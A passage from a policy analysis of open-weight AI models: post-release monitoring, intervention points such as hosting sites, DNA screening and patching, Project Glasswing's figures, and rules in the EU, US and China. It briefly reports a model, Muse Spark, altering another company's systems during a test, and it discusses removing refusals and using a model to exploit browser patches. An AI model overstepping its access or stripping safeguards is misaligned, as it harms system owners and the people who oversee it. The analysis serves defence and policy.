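Knowing that a derivative exists does not show what it can do, so a developer could test the most downloaded versions of its model every month or so, using the same tests as before release. It should prioritize versions that have had their refusals removed or been retrained in a sensitive field. Such tests could catch cases like METR's hypothetical biology start-up, which makes a model more dangerous without meaning to.

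Testing every model isn't feasible. Casper and colleagues note that platforms already struggle to find models that break the platforms' rules, and that tests which include further fine-tuning cost much more than asking a model questions. Popularity is only a rough guide to danger. A version that 50 people have downloaded may matter more than one that 50,000 use for role-playing games, so some of the testing budget should go to unpopular models with worrying descriptions.

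A test result also goes out of date, even though the weights stay the same. New software for running models as agents can make an old model better at hacking, so a developer would need to repeat the tests when such software improves.

### Indirect evidence of use and harm

Since developers cannot see prompts on other people's machines, Tse and colleagues suggest looking at the abuse of comparable closed services. If Anthropic or OpenAI reports that criminals are using its model to sort stolen data, the developer of a similarly capable open model can reasonably assume that somebody is trying the same thing with theirs. Developers can learn from these reports what kinds of misuse to expect, but not how much. People banned from a closed service may switch to open models, so a fall in abuse on closed services could mean that misuse of open ones has risen.

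Incident databases collect reports of harm from the press, companies and the public. They can show a new type of harm spreading, but victims seldom know which model was involved, let alone which version. Rather than just asking for these details, a database would do better to ask for evidence that lets someone else identify the model, such as the original image file or the address of the website that produced the image.

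A computer seized by police may contain the model, any add-on files, the prompts and the results, which together show how an offender used the model. Hardly anyone else can see this evidence, but it arrives late, covers only people the police already suspected, and may stay confidential until a trial. Police could pass on the model's name and version without revealing anything about the case, and that would be enough for a developer to notice that the same derivative kept turning up.

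Security companies and government response teams also exchange technical details of attacks, such as samples of malware and the internet addresses it contacts. LameHug, the malware that Ukraine's response team attributed to Russian hackers, requested an Alibaba model by name from Hugging Face. Once defenders share a detail like that, others can search their own networks for the same request.

### Privacy and private copies

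A developer could ship its model with software that reports how people use it. Criminals would delete the software, so it would mostly collect information about honest users. Hospitals and banks that chose open weights for confidentiality would also object.

Watermarks intrude less on privacy if every copy of a model carries the same one, because a match then identifies the model and not the person who used it. Zhao and colleagues found that text marked with one key rarely triggers the detector for another key. A developer could therefore give each approved tester a differently marked copy and might be able to trace a leak. Giving each member of the public a copy with its own key would be far more troubling, because it could expose an anonymous whistleblower who used a model to polish a letter. Detection also raises a privacy problem if only the developer can run the detector, as with OpenStamp,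 because anyone who wants to check a confidential document has to send it to the developer.

Someone who downloads a model once, modifies it offline and shares it with nobody is almost invisible to all these methods. Repository maps do not include the new version, and nobody else can test it or compare its weights. A watermark might survive in text that reaches other people, but someone can plan an attack without producing any such text. Monitoring therefore works best on hobbyists, companies and criminals who advertise, and worst on disciplined groups and states. Finding no dangerous derivative on Hugging Face is decent evidence that the open-model community is not sharing one publicly, but very weak evidence that no capable group has made one.

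### What monitoring can change

Monitoring can improve the developer's next decision, even though it cannot bring a model back. Before release, a developer could write down predictions, for example that nobody will publish a version with the filtered-out biology knowledge restored within six months. If somebody does in three weeks, the developer knows not to rely on the same filter again.

Monitoring can also produce warnings specific enough to act on. If tests show that a new derivative is unusually good at exploiting one type of database software, the software's makers can look for the flaws before attackers do, and companies that use it can restrict access until a fix arrives. They could do much less with a general warning that open models are getting better at hacking.

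Evidence about ancestry can help a platform recognise a model it has removed when someone uploads it again under another name. AISI also suggests replacing a withdrawn model with a safer one so that the old version becomes obsolete sooner, and download counts would show whether people were switching. People who want the dangerous version will keep it, so replacement works better for preventing accidents than for preventing crime.

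Tracing an attack to a person is harder. A watermark or an intercepted request may identify the model, and a family tree may identify the derivative that was used. That could help a developer find out which safeguards failed. But thousands of people may have the same files, so investigators would still need other evidence, such as payment records or a seized computer, to find the attacker.

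## Who can still prevent harm after release?

Someone who has a model's weights usually still needs other people's services or mistakes to do serious harm. A hacking gang has to rent chips and find victims who haven't installed the latest security updates. Someone who wants to make a virus has to get DNA from somewhere. People other than the developer can intervene at each of these points.

In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang map the organisations that handle an open model on its way to users. They wrote the paper for the nonprofit Partnership on AI after a workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2024. Their "value chain" runs from suppliers of chips and data to the developer, then to hosting sites, people who adapt the model, businesses that build products on it, and platforms where the output spreads. To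 limit fake intimate images, for example, the developer can screen its training data, a hosting site can remove models made to produce them, an app maker can add detection and a way to report abuse, and a social network can limit their spread. Srikumar and colleagues warn that with so many parties involved, responsibilities can be neglected.

The table adds DNA suppliers, hospitals and police to Srikumar and colleagues' chain, which does not include them because they never handle the model. Srikumar and colleagues put measures such as laboratory biosecurity under "public safety", which they think may be needed to address deliberate misuse.

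| Step towards harm | Who can intervene | Whom this mostly stops | How others avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | Hosting sites | Casual users | Another site, BitTorrent, a private copy |
| Running it | Cloud companies, and firms that host models for others | People without suitable hardware or a believable identity | A careless provider, a stolen identity, a smaller model at home |
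| Using a product built on it | The business that deploys it | Careless staff, and customers who misuse the product | Running the model directly |
| Getting dangerous materials | DNA suppliers | Novices who order openly | Suppliers that don't screen, disguised orders |
| Breaking into a system | Software makers and system owners | Attackers who rely on known flaws | Unknown flaws, victims who update late |
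| Spreading the output | Social networks and app stores | People who want a large audience | Encrypted messages, private forums |
| Profiting and doing it again | Police and payment companies | People they can identify and reach | Living abroad, untraceable payment |

Multiplying the shares of attackers who get past each of these obstacles underestimates how many get past all of them. If three obstacles each stopped half of all attackers independently, only one in eight would get past all three. But someone patient enough to get around one is more likely than average to get around the next. The obstacles mainly stop impulsive and unskilled people, who are also the most likely to need a model's help.

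### Removing models from hosting sites

Srikumar and colleagues give hosting sites the main responsibility for moderating the models they carry. A site can wait for complaints, using a standard form so that staff can handle many at once, or it can review each model before anyone can download it. Prior review would catch more, but it would slow down developers who upload a new version every few days, and it might turn the site from a neutral platform into a publisher. It would also be expensive, since a site that received 2,000 models a day would need 125 full-time reviewers if each check took half an hour.

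Removal is easiest to justify when a model has only one plausible use, as with an add-on file that reproduces the face of an abuse victim. A general-purpose model that does not refuse requests is harder to judge, because both security researchers and criminals want it. A site can also compute a code from a banned file and use it to block exact copies, though changing a few weights defeats this simple check.

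Civitai's ban on models that imitate real people probably made such models harder to find for people who had no copy. The site introduced the ban in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face, but that is only about a seventh of the 34,439 celebrity variants that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai.

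### Checking customers

Banks have to establish who their customers are, and cloud companies could do the same before renting out large numbers of chips. A cloud company knows who is paying and for how many chips, though it normally can't see what a customer does on a rented machine without breaking the confidentiality it offers.

Most interest in such checks has come from people worried about the training of new frontier models, which takes far more computing than misusing an existing one. A 2023 US executive order, for example, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training. By the calculation used earlier, fine-tuning Inkling on 300 million tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth as many. A check meant to catch misuse of open models would have to cover anyone who rents forty chips for a few days, including many start-ups and university laboratories. It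 would stop some amateurs, but an organised gang could get around it by using a front company, a reseller or a provider in another country.

Firms that run open models for paying customers can do more, because they receive the prompts. Srikumar and colleagues point out that these firms can monitor use much as the maker of an application can. However, they may not do so. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments at Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 attacked the Firefox web browser through commercial providers. No provider, including Z.ai itself, refused a request or applied a safeguard. The researchers had presented the task as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. The result is evidence against the providers' monitoring of content. We learn little from it about customer checks, because an identity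 check might correctly have let honest researchers through.

Businesses that build an open model into a product have the most influence over accidents. They can keep the filters on and restrict what the model may do on their networks, as the firm testing Kimi K3 should have done with its internet connection. Srikumar and colleagues note that safeguards designed for a particular use are expensive for small organisations. Such organisations are also the least likely to have anyone who understands how fine-tuning changed the model.

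### Screening DNA orders

Someone who uses a model to plan a biological attack may need to buy synthetic DNA. A supplier can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins, and check that the customer is a real laboratory with a reason to order the DNA. These checks don't depend on whether the customer used a model, or on which one.

The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to screen their orders. The group has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. Screening would not necessarily stop 80% of attackers, because an attacker can choose the supplier. An attacker who doesn't know about screening has a good chance of running into it, but one who does know, perhaps because a model without safeguards explained it, will look for a supplier outside the group.

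Suppliers that screen orders can also miss dangerous ones. In 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described an authorised test in which they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers shipped them. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used AI to change the sequences of known toxins so that screening software might miss them. After the software makers updated their tools, the tools caught on average 97% of the redesigns that seemed most likely to work.

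The two results concern different weaknesses. The first requires suppliers to share information about orders, since a buyer can split an order among several companies so that none of them sees enough of the sequence to worry. Better software addresses the second. Benchtop DNA synthesizers may let a buyer avoid suppliers altogether, unless the machines screen sequences themselves. An attacker who gets the DNA still has to turn it into a virus, which most novices in Hong and colleagues' trial could not do. Screening therefore works best as an addition to the difficulty of the laboratory work, and it will matter more if models make that work easier.

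### Detecting abusive images

Platforms find known images of child abuse by computing a short code, called a hash, from each uploaded picture and checking it against a database of hashes from confirmed images. Hashes designed for images usually still match after someone resizes or recompresses a file. Srikumar and colleagues recommend that developers run the same check on their training data so that models don't learn from images of real abuse.

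Matching can't detect a newly generated image because the image isn't in the database yet. Once analysts have confirmed and hashed it, platforms can block further copies, which spares the victim some harm if the image shows a real child. But an offender with an add-on file can make another picture in seconds. To find new material, platforms need classifiers that analyze what a picture shows. Classifiers make more mistakes than matching does, and a mistake can mean accusing a parent of abuse over a holiday photograph, so a person has to check the results.

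Neither method works on images that an offender keeps at home or sends with end-to-end encryption, which hides messages from the company carrying them. Srikumar and colleagues mention research suggesting that platforms can fight abuse without reading private messages. One way is to use reports from recipients, which help when a classmate receives a fake nude and objects, but not on a forum where every member wants the pictures.

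### Patching faster

A security fix, or patch, protects a machine only after someone installs it. With open-source software, anyone can read the fix as soon as a programmer adds it to the public code, which may be days before users receive it.

Ament and colleagues measured how well an open model can exploit this gap. They had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had published but not yet shipped. The model then built a web page that read a file from any visitor's computer and sent the file to the attacker. The method worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

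Setting up the experiment cost over $100,000. All the attacks on the most recent versions relied on an unpublished flaw as well as the published fixes, and Mozilla has since repaired that flaw. The team spent a similar sum on Google's Chrome without success. So a moderately funded gang can exploit patch gaps in at least some well-maintained software, and an attacker who copied a finished set-up could avoid most of the initial expense.

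Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix is published at the start of the week, an attacker who needs two days to exploit the flaw still has five days to use it before the next update. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. They also advise against publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Browsers are an easy case because they update themselves. A hospital may have to test each update on equipment that patients depend on, and some machines run software whose maker no longer exists.

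Owners can also limit the damage from unpatched flaws by requiring a second login step or keeping records that reveal an intruder. Police can shut down the networks that criminals use, as an international operation did in 2026 with SocGholish, which spread malware disguised as software updates. Lawfare compares such takedowns to mowing the lawn, because the criminals lose time and money but often come back.

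### Adapting while the gap lasts

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give a general account of such measures in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability once a given number of people have it. They expect a different strategy, stopping people from getting the ability, to become harder as more developers catch up.

Society can adapt at three points on the path to harm. It can avoid a harmful use, for instance by making prosecution more likely. It can defend against the use, so that an attempted attack fails, or it can remedy the damage afterwards. For ransomware, patching is a defence and restoring files from backups is a remedy. A hospital with good backups may refuse to pay, which makes the next attack less attractive.

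Defenders need time to adapt, and they get some because open models lag closed ones by a few months. This time is useful only if the owners of a closed model share the model with defenders, and if defenders can fix flaws as fast as the model finds them. If the owners worked on a closed model in secret and then suddenly released it to the public, defenders would have no time to adapt.

The argument is also weaker for harms that nobody can patch. For example, a few months' warning that image models are about to improve does little to protect a teenager whose photographs are already online.

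### Project Glasswing

The largest test of the idea so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the company's update that day, *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in fields such as power, water and healthcare.

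The head start ended in late August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a comparable model. Less than three months earlier, on 2 June, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other developers to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

Nobody outside the project knows how many of the 10,000 flaws defenders had fixed by then. Most were in the partners' own products, and Anthropic has given no overall count of repairs. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software without telling anyone. Some signs are encouraging. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model, and one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times the company's usual number of patches.

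Anthropic does publish figures for a separate effort, in which it scans open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers. The May figures come from Anthropic's update and a mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Garrity (2026) recorded the September figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and the latest are on Anthropic's own page (Anthropic, 2026).

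| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,500 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, maintainers had patched roughly 400 of these flaws, about one in six of those they had heard about and under 2% of everything the models had flagged. Between September and November, they patched a little under four a day. At that rate, clearing the reports still open in November would take about three years.

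These numbers make the project look worse than it was. Many of the possible flaws are unconfirmed or minor. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 by November, and Anthropic had them start with the most serious. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably misses some patches. And a few repairs can protect many people. One was to wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, where a flaw would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website.

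The figures can also overstate how well users are protected, because "patched" means only that a maintainer has released a fix. Anthropic says this does not guarantee that people have widely installed it.

Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, takes a harsher view. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in November, 15 more than in September. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic's figure of 629 is higher because it includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, while 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list of individual findings. The larger figure seems the better measure of how much software is safer. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it too has something to gain from the comparison.

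VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and concludes that the danger was exaggerated. But the low number could also be explained by maintainers repairing the flaws in time, and we can't tell from this figure which explanation is right.

#### Why so few fixes?

Finding software flaws now takes little effort, but people still have to check and repair them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October its models had produced more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Many maintainers are volunteers, and by May some had already asked Anthropic to slow down. The company said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but such an average can include only flaws already patched, and at that point maintainers had patched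 just 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

Poor reports also take up maintainers' time. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings and ended up with one minor flaw. Since late October, curl has required low- and medium-severity reports to be filed publicly because it receives so many. Attackers can now read those reports as soon as the maintainers can.

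Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning project that checks every finding and prepares a demonstration before contacting anyone. He reports that maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. He is describing his own product, and a small project can choose easy cases, but the result fits the complaint from curl. Companies that own their code also fix flaws faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic tool used it to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in software they controlled.

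Glasswing gave defenders a head start, and large companies appear to have used it. But the volunteers who maintain much of the software those companies rely on had mostly not caught up when the open model was released. In October, Todd still described repair as the bottleneck in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. A longer delay before the open model's release would have helped, but more people to write patches might have helped sooner.

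### Who should pay?

Relying on these defences shifts the burden from developers to everyone else. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, a clinic with no say in the release had to update its computers sooner than it had planned, and it will have to do so again when the next model appears. A developer that doesn't bear this burden has less reason to delay a release or filter its training data. Those who adapt most slowly, such as small charities and poor countries, will suffer most of the harm.

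The usual reply is that society needs these defences anyway. A software patch protects a clinic whether the attacker uses an open model, a closed model with its safeguards bypassed, or stolen weights. It works equally well against an attacker using a model from a country whose developers ignore other countries' rules, and against a skilled attacker with no model. DNA screening has the same advantage. No restriction on a single developer protects against all of these threats.

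This is a good argument for building the defences, but not for making the public pay for all of them or for letting a developer publish as soon as it likes. The public needs defences whatever any one developer does, but it can still ask a developer to pay for the extra defences its release makes necessary.

A developer's share is hard to work out. One release adds to a risk that many others have created, and closed models find the same flaws, so charging only the developers of open models would be arbitrary. Developers abroad might refuse to pay. A charge per download would fall heavily on the developer of a popular model that does no harm.

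Repair costs are easier to estimate for the software flaws that a developer finds by running its own model before release. Z.ai listed 2,436 of them when it announced GLM-5.3. If each took 20 hours of skilled work to check and repair, at $100 an hour, the total would be just under $5 million, which a company that trains frontier models could afford. It could pay maintainers directly, or hire people to confirm each flaw and draft a patch before sending a report. Anthropic has done some of this by paying outside firms to check findings and by working with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers handle reports. Some of the work would still take months, because people need time to learn an old program well.

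It is clearer who should pay other costs. Technology companies that sell products built on free software gain from every repair to it, with or without AI, and could fund its maintainers permanently. DNA suppliers can raise their prices to cover screening, but those that screen may lose customers to those that don't, which is a reason to require all suppliers to screen. Taxpayers will probably have to pay for police, and for security in public hospitals and water systems, because nobody else has enough reason to.

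## What do governments require of those who publish weights?

Unless a law requires it, a developer can choose whether to pay for repairs or test what a modified copy can do. A law that takes effect before publication can change what the public receives, but after publication it can do little more than punish the developer or warn everyone else. Whether a law binds foreign developers also matters, because most of the strongest open models come from China.

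| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it act before release? | Does it bind foreign developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Yes, for the largest models | Yes, if they offer the model in the EU |
| US federal review of frontier models | Voluntary | Yes, but reportedly exempts open models | Reportedly asks only US companies |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Requires disclosure by release day, but no approval | No exemption, but hard to enforce |
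| US export controls | Do not cover published weights | Can restrict chips and unpublished weights | Yes, if they need American chips |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Recommendations | Only as advice | No |
| China's draft export list | Draft, with registration already required | Yes | No, it covers exports from China |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Only by making developers more careful | Yes |

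### Europe's exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever they are based. These providers must document the model, give information about it to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Providers of open-source models need only a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. Outsiders can inspect a published model, so documents about it add less, but they can't tell from the weights what data it was trained on. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require special permission above a certain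 number of users, but allow narrow restrictions on dangerous uses.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning dangers serious enough to affect society across the EU. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be long before training ends. The Act's preamble says this notice is especially valuable for models that will become open-source, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release.

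The computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Thinking Machines' Inkling uses a small share of its weights for each token, so by the earlier rule of thumb it would reach 10²⁵ operations after training on about 41 trillion tokens. A model of the same size that used all its weights for every token would reach that number after fewer than two trillion. Developers of efficient models can therefore train on more data before reaching the threshold, even if their models are just as good at hacking.

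Providers of models above the threshold must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signatories decide in advance which risks they will accept and assess four dangers: hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They send the results to the EU's AI Office by the time they release the model.

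The Code calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer plans to release the model. Testers must also try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities. On a strict reading, a developer would have to run something like OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, and testing only the version trained to refuse harmful requests would fall short. The developer's duty under the Code to protect the weights from theft ends when it publishes them.

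The Act's duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, gets that extra time, but gpt-oss was released three days too late to qualify. The delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and did not change these dates.

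Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but collecting one from a company with no office or customers in Europe would be difficult. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model, though downloaded copies would remain. The first list of the Code's signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese company, and Meta had refused to sign. Companies that haven't signed still have to obey the Act, but the Commission has to check their compliance some other way.

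#### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If they can't determine that amount and the original has systemic risk, they use a third of the 10²⁵ threshold instead. At the prices assumed earlier, that much training would cost about $7 million.

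Removing a model's refusals for $500 takes about 14,000 times less computing, so the person who does it doesn't become a provider. The rule spares thousands of small businesses that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes. But it depends on the size of a change rather than its danger, so the AI Act's duties for model providers don't cover most of the tampering described earlier.

### The United States: review for closed models only

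In July 2024, the federal government's advisers at NTIA recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. They proposed that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and prepare to act on any it found. NTIA counted a risk as a reason for restriction only if it exceeded the risks from closed models, from other technology and from open models already released. It added that the existence of equally unsafe models did not make it wise to publish an unsafe one.

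The Trump administration supported open release more strongly. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), White House official Michael Kratsios said in August 2025 that America needed to offer the best open models for others to build on.

A June 2026 executive order then set up government testing of powerful models before release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the testing framework, finished in August, asks only makers of closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability to submit them. Submission is voluntary, though industry executives said skipping it would be risky. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported that open models are exempt.

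Outsiders cannot check these reports against the framework. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished in mid-October and that it was unclear which models it covered. The administration had shown it to some companies, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration largely left out open-source developers.

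The exemption is hard to defend on grounds of risk, because a government can do the most about an open model before its release. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark, whose closed version 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would exempt it from a review that a closed version might face. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies, which opposed restrictions that some officials had suggested on Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees with the companies that a general ban would be a terrible idea.

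Testing an open model with its safeguards removed could reveal a dangerous ability in time to delay publication. The common objection to reviewing open models, that their safeguards are easy to remove, therefore applies only to reviews that test nothing except refusals.

CAISI, the government's testing centre, doesn't need anyone's permission to examine open models, because it can download them like anybody else. But this means it often tests them too late to affect the release. Its verdict on GLM-5.3, for example, came about three weeks after Z.ai had published the weights. CAISI uses its findings to warn defenders and inform policy, but they don't oblige Z.ai to do anything.

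#### State law and bills in Congress

California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. They must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions by the time they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

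The law does not count information that people can already get from sources other than AI models. This is a kind of marginal-risk test with a fixed baseline, so a developer cannot excuse dangerous help by pointing to an earlier open model that provides the same help. The state cannot block a release, but it can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks the disclosure rules or its own framework. A Chinese laboratory with no assets in California might ignore such a penalty.

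SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is also easy to stay under. Inkling would need about 400 trillion tokens of training to reach it, and people can do a great deal of harm with an image model far below that threshold.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in Congress, would pause advanced AI development. The pause would take effect earlier than any rule about publication. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) supports a pause on frontier development but argues that it doesn't require banning open weights. danielms works for a company that serves open models.

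The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* instead proposes giving AI companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security. In exchange, they would have to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Only companies that wanted the protection would have to meet these requirements.

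### Why export controls have little hold on published weights

Export controls let a government require a licence before technology goes to a foreign country or person. American rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can obtain without restriction, such as published weights. A January 2025 rule from the Biden administration required licences for the weights of the most advanced models, but it applied only to closed models, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The government never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

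The exemption also has a practical reason. As Tech Policy Press explains, nobody can contain weights once they have spread around the world. A licence works only when an exporter can identify the recipient and refuse to ship. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, Sherman (2026) observes that export controls have worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods.

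In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to an AI model for the first time. It required a licence for any foreign person to use two closed Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The order's legal basis is disputed, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that existing rules do not treat potential access alone as a release of technology. But the order had an immediate effect because Anthropic controlled the service. No American order could have shut off GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released its weights the next day and advertised access without borders.

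Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is the period before publication, when an American developer still has the only copy. Requiring a licence then might conflict with constitutional free speech protections. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. These might include a deadline for the government's decision and a quick appeal to a court.

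Governments can also restrict access to computing power, and this is the control that reaches Chinese developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. This may slow the training of the next open model, but it does not affect models already published, and it is not aimed at small renters such as a gang using forty chips. Just Security concludes that export controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

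A government could also act against the companies that distribute and run a model. MacCarthy wants the US to ban models that fail a safety review and to enforce the ban through Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Determined criminals would find other copies, but ordinary businesses would stop using the model. MacCarthy would also make review a condition of selling in the US, which would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate before release. That is probably the US's best way to influence them, though it works only on companies that want American customers.

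### China: power to stop releases, but little sign of using it

China matters most here because its government can intervene before the developers of the leading open models publish them. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. Open models have brought Chinese companies customers, investment and influence abroad. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the state already monitors who says what online. An increase in cyber threats to China's own interests seems more likely to change it.

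TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 in September 2026. Such frameworks offer guidance and carry no penalties. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 recommends that open-source developers and their communities work more closely to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security. Developers could follow this advice before release, but it would not force them to withhold a dangerous model. China's binding rules on generative AI are stricter, but they mainly cover services offered to the public in China.

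China's commerce ministry published a draft in October 2026 that could affect releases more directly. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The draft excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, so it would not apply to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

For new releases, the ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences to companies that open-source AI technology, so that they could export it almost as soon as they reported it. The government would then know about releases in advance but would not normally prevent them. However, the draft also bans exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restricts AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. The spokesperson did not explain whether automatic licences would be available for banned technologies. If not, the ministry could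 block the release of a future model like GLM-5.3. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, adds that the draft bans exporting the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data.

Public comments closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before transferring the listed technologies abroad or licensing them for use there. The notice doesn't explicitly mention public release, but a licence that lets everyone use a model would seem to include people abroad. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the notice, so the registration requirement has not ended open releases.

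### Who answers when a stranger modifies the model?

Suppose a stranger removes a model's refusals and posts the modified version anonymously, and a gang uses it to shut down a hospital. The gang is responsible, and perhaps the stranger is too, but police may find neither. The hospital and its patients will then seek redress from the company that published the original model.

In the US, a victim suing for negligence generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Someone else's crime can break that causal link unless it was foreseeable. Developers would struggle to argue that the removal of refusals is unforeseeable, since it happens to every popular model, but courts have yet to settle how far this reasoning applies to open weights. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have spelled out a duty of reasonable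 care for developers of the largest models. The original developer would have kept that duty for modified versions until someone else spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. California later passed SB 53, which requires disclosure instead.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving carelessness. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market takes on the manufacturer's liability. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may protect a hobbyist who posts a model with its safeguards removed. It is less clear whether this exclusion protects a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so an injured patient could sue but a hospital could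 not recover its own losses.

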